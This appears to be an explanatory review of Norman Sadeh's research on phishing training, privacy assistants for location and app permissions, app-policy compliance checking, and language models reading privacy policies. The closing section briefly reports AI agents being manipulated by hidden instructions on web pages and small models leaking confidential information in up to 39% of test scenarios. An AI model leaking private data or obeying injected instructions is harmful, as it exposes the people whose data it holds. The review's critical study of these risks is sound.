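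Most of the evidence in favor of training compares the same organizations before and after it. KnowBe4, a training company, reported that staff in education were 88% less likely to fall for test emails after a year, according to Campus Technology's *Training Cuts Phishing Success* (2018). Tóth (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed over 1,300 employees of 20 organizations for a year and found that training halved successful attacks within six months. Neither responds directly to the large trials. One email can fool 15 times as many people as another, so a drop over time is hard to interpret without an untrained group for comparison.

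The best argument for training comes from the UC San Diego trial itself. Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who had received interactive training but not completed a session. Those who completed one may have been more careful people to begin with, but completing a static page had no such benefit, so the interactive lesson may have taught them something. The trial didn't measure whether training made people report attacks sooner, which could protect colleagues who hadn't yet opened the email.

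A later experiment by the ETH Zurich group, as Ho and colleagues describe it, did find a small benefit from training, but employees who were only emailed a warning about consequences for future failures did equally well. The reminder may therefore matter more than the lesson. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, also found training ineffective, using a standard scale for the difficulty of phishing emails. The CMU researchers were probably right that people can learn from a mistake if they stop to read about it, but most people at work don't stop. The large controlled trials have not reproduced the "drastic" reductions in the university's account of Wombat.

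### A security assistant

Sadeh's more recent work also deals with people who ignore security advice, but it starts with their own questions. In *Generating Effective Answers to People's Everyday Cybersecurity Questions*, Balaji, Duesterwald and colleagues first tested two popular chatbots with seven questions they had made up. The answers were generally accurate but often gave people little reason to act on them.

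*Can a Cybersecurity Question Answering Assistant Help Change User Behavior?* (Duesterwald, Yang and Sadeh, February 2025) reports a test with people's own questions. The researchers built a Chrome extension using GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The extension checked that a question was about computer security or privacy before answering it. For half of the participants, it also instructed the model to write for someone without technical expertise and explain the risks of ignoring its advice. The idea came from protection motivation theory, according to which people are more likely to protect themselves if they understand a threat and know what to do about it.

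The 51 participants who finished the study used the assistant for ten days. They had to ask at least two questions a day, and each evening they rated the answers and said whether they had followed the advice. They asked over 1,100 questions in all, more than 70% of them outside the categories in the first study.

| | With added instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Had followed the advice | 51% | 40% |
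| Had followed it or planned to | 81% | 67% |
| Found the answer very helpful | 72% | 65% |

The paper sometimes calls these percentages of participants, but they must be percentages of answers, because an 11-point gap among 51 people could not be as statistically significant as the paper reports. Each person gave about 20 answers, and one person's answers are likely to be similar. Unless the analysis accounted for this, it overstates how certain the result is.

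The researchers describe the difference as a change in actual behavior, but they relied on what participants told them. People who had just read about the dangers of ignoring advice may have been more reluctant to admit ignoring it. Both groups also had the assistant, so the experiment tested the added instruction and could not show whether people would have done just as well with a search engine.

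## Studies of phone users and apps, and his case for AI privacy assistants

Sadeh came to privacy through location services. In Brussels he had argued that mobile services should adapt to what people are doing, and the Mobile Commerce Lab began by building such services. These require users' locations, so users have to be willing to share them. *Understanding and capturing people's privacy policies in a mobile social networking application* (Sadeh, Hong et al., 2008) described PeopleFinder, which let people share their location with selected friends, relatives and colleagues. The researchers used it to study what people wanted to keep private.

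### Location sharing

The lab then examined how detailed such privacy settings should be. In November 2009, 27 people carried Nokia phones that tracked them for three weeks. Each day they reviewed every place where they had spent more than 15 minutes and marked whether they would have been comfortable sharing it with various groups. Kelley, Benisch and colleagues (2010) analyzed the answers about advertisers in *When Are Users Comfortable Sharing Locations with Advertisers?* Participants would have shared their location 47.5% of the time during business hours and 35.8% at other times. They were more protective of the place they visited most, which was probably home.

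A yes-or-no setting handles such preferences badly. The researchers scored settings by how much sharing they allowed, with a penalty *c* for each mistake. In simplified form:

score = hours rightly shared − *c* × hours wrongly shared

Suppose someone is happy to share their location during 40 working hours a week but wants the other 128 hours kept private, and *c* is 20. With only an on/off setting, sharing all the time scores 40 − 20 × 128 = −2,520, so the best choice is to share nothing. A single rule that allows sharing on "weekdays from 9 to 5" scores 40.

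Kelley and colleagues calculated each participant's best rules under six kinds of settings, from a simple opt-in to combinations of place, time and day of the week. When *c* was 15 or more, the most detailed settings allowed nearly three times as much sharing as the opt-in. One or two rules per person produced much of this gain, so greater accuracy didn't seem to require much effort.

But a program chose those rules using answers each person had already given. Real users have to predict which rules will suit them, and the study didn't test whether they can. The participants were also mostly students, and only 27 of the 111 people who filled in the first survey finished the study.

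Zipano, the lab's spin-off, used the results in a sales presentation. In *More Control More Sharing*, Baum (2010) told an industry audience that richer settings would produce 2.5 times as much sharing with advertisers. Better control can benefit both users and advertisers, but a company that earns money from sharing has little reason to offer settings that reduce it.

Ready-made profiles could save people from writing any rules. Wilson, Cranshaw and colleagues found in *Privacy Manipulation and Acclimation in a Location Sharing Application* (2013) that the profile people started with still affected their sharing weeks later. Whoever chooses the starting profile therefore has considerable influence over what people share.

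Livehoods (2012) used about 18 million check-ins on a social network to group nearby places that attracted the same people. The resulting areas often crossed official neighborhood boundaries.

### From permission settings to recommendations

Smartphone apps made the problem much larger, because a phone can hold dozens of apps that each request several kinds of data. Few people will decide carefully on every request, so Sadeh's group looked for patterns that would let software make most of these decisions in advance.

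Jialiu Lin, Bin Liu, Sadeh and Jason Hong began with the reasons apps want data. For *Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences* (2014), they analyzed apps' code to distinguish, for example, between a map that needs a location to work and a game that passes it to an advertising network. They then asked 725 people online how comfortable they were with such uses, covering 837 apps. Four groups emerged:

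- "Conservatives" disliked most uses of sensitive data.
- "Unconcerned" users accepted most of them.
- "Advanced users" accepted data use that an app needed to function but objected to uses such as advertising.
- "Fence-sitters", the largest group, had no strong feelings about most uses.

This was a survey, and people may say they dislike something they routinely allow. Liu, Lin and Sadeh had better evidence in another 2014 paper, *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones*, which analyzed the settings of 4.8 million people who used a permission manager on their own phones. They again found that a small number of profiles could capture much of the variety in those settings.

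*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), a field study, tested whether people would change their settings if they knew what their apps were doing. Its lead author was Hazim Almuhimedi, a doctoral student, and the team included the CMU researchers Yuvraj Agarwal, Florian Schaub and Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy. They followed 23 Android users for about three weeks. The participants first used their phones as usual, then received App Ops, a permission manager that Google had built into Android and later hidden. Finally, they received privacy nudges, daily messages showing how often apps had collected a certain kind of data. The paper's title comes from a nudge that covered 14 days.

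| | With the permission manager | After nudges began |
|---|---|---|
| Times participants reviewed permissions | 51 | 69 |
| Permissions they restricted | 272 | 122 more |
| Apps affected | 76 | 47 |

Participants made most of their first changes within a few days and then largely stopped, so the second burst of activity probably came from the nudges. But the study had only 23 participants, and all of them received the nudges after the permission manager. It also couldn't show how long people would keep responding to daily messages.

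The 2016 assistant combined profiles with nudges. Bin Liu led the study, *Follow My Recommendations*, for which the team won its IAPP award. The assistant worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected permission settings from 84 Android users and grouped similar ones into seven profiles.
2. The assistant asked a new user up to five yes-or-no questions about the apps on the phone, such as whether social apps should generally have access to the user's location.
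3. It used the answers to assign the user to a profile.
4. For each app and permission, a classifier predicted whether someone with that profile would want to deny access.
5. The assistant listed the permissions it recommended denying, and the user could accept all of them, some or none.

In the field test, 72 participants used their own phones. Users accepted 78.7% of the recommendations. The assistant then sent them daily nudges to reconsider, but they reversed only 5.1% of the settings they had accepted.

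This is the best evidence for Sadeh's approach, because people were changing real settings on phones they used every day. Answering five questions is also far less work than reviewing every permission. People reversed few of the changes, which suggests that few recommendations caused serious problems, such as breaking an app.

The result is weaker evidence that the assistant accurately predicted what people wanted. Wilson and colleagues had already found that people tend to stay near the settings they start with, and many participants might have accepted quite different advice because it came from a university. Giving some users recommendations from the wrong profile would have tested whether people accepted the advice because it suited them or just because it was offered. The assistant also required a "rooted" phone, one whose owner has removed Android's usual restrictions, so the participants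 probably knew more about technology than most people.

That requirement also limited its use outside research. The Personalized Privacy Assistant Project, which Sadeh led, released the assistant in Google's app store in 2017 for rooted phones only and hoped to make it available to everyone later. His group returned to the original trade-off in *The Best of Both Worlds* (Smullen, Feng and colleagues, 2020). Settings that distinguish between purposes match people's preferences better, but there are many more of them. The group found that machine learning could both improve accuracy and reduce the number of decisions people had to make.

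### Comparing apps with their privacy policies

A permission setting can't show whether a company is honest about what it does with the data. Sadeh's other large project, the Usable Privacy Policy Project, used crowdsourcing and machine learning to extract information about companies' data practices from their privacy policies. The law professor Joel Reidenberg of Fordham University was one of his main partners. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Reidenberg, Sadeh and others found that even experts sometimes disagreed about what a policy meant, especially on data sharing. A program trained and tested on experts' answers can't do much better than the experts.

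Sebastian Zimmeck, then a researcher in Sadeh's group, led the work on comparing policies with apps. Their largest study, *MAPS* (2019), covered 1,035,853 Android apps. For each one, the system did three things:

1. It searched the app's code for instructions that collect data such as location or device identifiers, and checked whether they belonged to the developer or to an outside company such as an advertising network.
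2. It used classifiers, trained on 350 policies that legal experts had annotated, to find out which of these practices the policy disclosed.
3. It flagged a potential compliance problem if the code contained a practice that the policy didn't disclose.

Many apps had no policy at all. About 12.1% had at least one potential problem involving location, or roughly 125,000 apps.

A flag is a good reason to examine an app, but it doesn't prove the developer broke the law. The system read the code without running it, so it could flag an instruction that the app never uses. The classifier could also overlook a disclosure. Even if a disclosure is missing, whether that is illegal depends on which law applies. An app without flags isn't necessarily safe either, because its code reveals little about what the company does with data on its servers.

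The classifiers' error rates were sometimes high. In a later test of classifiers trained on the same collection, the one for mobile carrier data found only 57% of the relevant disclosures. Even with perfect code analysis, an app that disclosed this practice would have had a 43% chance of being falsely flagged. The classifier for email addresses found 94%, so some flags deserved much more trust than others.

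Sadeh's biographies often say that this group was the first to combine the analysis of code and policies, but the scale of MAPS is a safer claim to originality. Rocky Slavin and colleagues, some of them in the same policy project, presented a framework for detecting policy violations in Android code in May 2016, several months before Zimmeck's first paper on the subject.

### Influence on companies and regulators

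ExpertFile's profile adds that Sadeh's work "has been credited" with influencing Apple, Google and Meta, and lists app permissions, privacy reminders, dashboards, compliance tools and privacy labels. It doesn't say who gave the credit or cite any document from the companies.

Sadeh's research may have influenced Apple's privacy labels. In a 2013 paper, Patrick Gage Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh tested a short summary of an app's data practices on its app store page. Apple introduced similar labels with iOS 14 in 2020 and, according to the project's own log, told the group shortly before announcing them. This suggests that Apple knew of the work, but doesn't show that it based its design on it. Sadeh's group was critical of Apple's labels. Many of the 24 iPhone users it interviewed for a 2022 paper misunderstood the labels or were dissatisfied with them.

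Permission managers are a weaker case. Google had built App Ops before the 2015 study, and the researchers used it in their experiment. Their results may have strengthened the argument for giving users such controls again, as Google did in Android 6 later that year. Google was also funding Sadeh's research on app preferences at the time, so its staff could easily have learned about it.

The evidence is more direct for regulators. California's attorney general piloted the group's compliance tool for several months in 2016. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, used the tool's results in comments to US regulators on connected cars.

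### Reading policies with language models

The older classifiers needed hundreds of hand-annotated policies and people who knew how to train them. In *Large Language Models* (Rodriguez, Yang et al., 2024), Sadeh and his colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could do the same task with only instructions. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the reported practices are really in the policy) with recall (how many of the practices in the policy the model reports):

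F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a simple prompt, the model scored about 85%. Adding definitions of each data type and two worked examples helped most, and together with other changes this raised the score to 90%. Asking about one data type at a time lowered the score, apparently because the model lost useful context. With the final prompt, the model scored 93.5% on 31 policies that the researchers had not used to develop the prompt, and 93.0% on OPP-115, the policy project's collection of 115 website policies.

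The paper calls this performance exceptional, but the direct comparison with older classifiers was roughly a draw:

| Data type | F1, GPT-4 Turbo | F1, older classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 95% | 96% |
| Device ID | 81% | 91% |
| Mobile carrier | 84% | 73% |
| Wi-Fi location | 64% | 63% |
| SIM serial number | 22% | 84% |
| Average of nine types, without SIM | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Average of all ten types | 77.9% | 85.8% |

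The researchers had good reason to leave out the SIM result, because the human annotators had confused SIM numbers with device serial numbers. But they looked for labeling errors where the model had done badly, and similar errors may have raised its scores elsewhere. The model still appears to have come close to specialized classifiers with much less preparation, which matters more to a small regulator than a few points of accuracy. When the researchers repeated the same requests at different times, about one response in ten differed from the usual answer.

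Newer models very likely read policies better, but they can't find information that a policy leaves out. The group has also worked since at least 2017 on software that answers people's own questions about policies, and many of those questions have no answer in the text.

### "No Privacy without AI"

Sadeh made the broader case for such tools in *No Privacy without AI*, a column dated April 13, 2026, in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He accepts that AI threatens privacy, since agents can read people's email, infer sensitive facts about them and act on what they infer. But he argues that data practices have become too complex for anyone to understand or manage without help, and concludes that AI is "indispensable."

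Zimmeck, one of Sadeh's closest collaborators, also warned in *Can AI agents protect our privacy?* (2026), an op-ed in *The Hill*, that agents that browse and book things for people "can also expose our personal data".

Sadeh's research supports his second claim well. People in the 2015 study did not know how often their apps collected their location, and they would have had to read dozens of policies to learn what happened to that data. This has become harder as connected devices have become more common. In 2020 his group released an app that shows people which sensors around them collect data, but it can only list devices that someone has registered.

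Even if people can't manage thousands of privacy decisions, it doesn't follow that they need software to make the decisions for them, because a rule could make most of the decisions unnecessary. For example, California requires businesses to honor Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that Zimmeck helped develop. It sends every website a request not to sell the user's data, which replaces many separate choices without AI.

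Many privacy advocates and lawyers would go further. IAPP's *A regulatory roadmap to AI and privacy* argues that AI has exposed the weakness of laws that expect people to manage their own privacy. King and Meinhardt (2024) argue that individual data rights can't prevent harms to society as a whole. Even Cranor, who runs the privacy engineering program with Sadeh, titled a 2024 column "Notice and Choice Cannot Stand Alone".

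Sadeh shares much of this criticism. In the abstract of a talk, *Privacy in the Age of AI and the Internet of Things*, he says that European and Californian privacy laws have had limited practical effect because they rely on "highly unrealistic expectations about what people can and will do". Policies have become longer, people face more choices, and companies still use misleading designs to steer them. This is a strong argument against laws that only add more notices and choices, but not against laws that ban a practice.

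Such a law still needs enforcement, and the case for using AI there is stronger than the case for personal assistants. No regulator can compare a million apps with their policies by hand. MAPS showed that software can at least find the apps worth checking. Using it this way puts the burden on companies instead of their users.

An assistant also has to see private information to protect it. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, objects that AI agents read people's messages and could leak them or be manipulated by hidden instructions on the internet. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) tested four small open models on 270 scenarios in which they had to keep something confidential, and the models leaked it in 24% to 39% of them. A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal activity which information was private, so they had apparently learned the distinction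 but didn't reliably act on it. Larger current models may do better, but an assistant with access to someone's whole inbox would need to be far more reliable than the models tested.

The objection depends heavily on the kind of assistant. The 2016 version needed only a few answers from the user and a list of apps and permissions, so it could give useful advice without reading any messages. The agents in Sadeh's column could do much more, but most of the additional risk comes from the access they would need.

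Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy and security?* asks whether companies are designing assistants to serve people or exploit them. The concern is serious because people in Sadeh's own research accepted nearly four-fifths of an assistant's recommendations and rarely reversed them. A company could use the same method to make people share more. Sadeh also has a stake in the idea, as a co-inventor on three US patents for personalized privacy assistants, the latest from 2025.

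People may nevertheless want the help. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy and then tested ideas for AI agents. People preferred agents that deal with data people have already shared, and they trusted an AI's accuracy more than their own efforts, which makes mistakes harder to catch. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, warns that fully automatic agents could make errors and opaque decisions, and proposes a compromise between automation and user control. Sadeh's 2016 assistant was already such a compromise, since it made recommendations and left the decision to the user.
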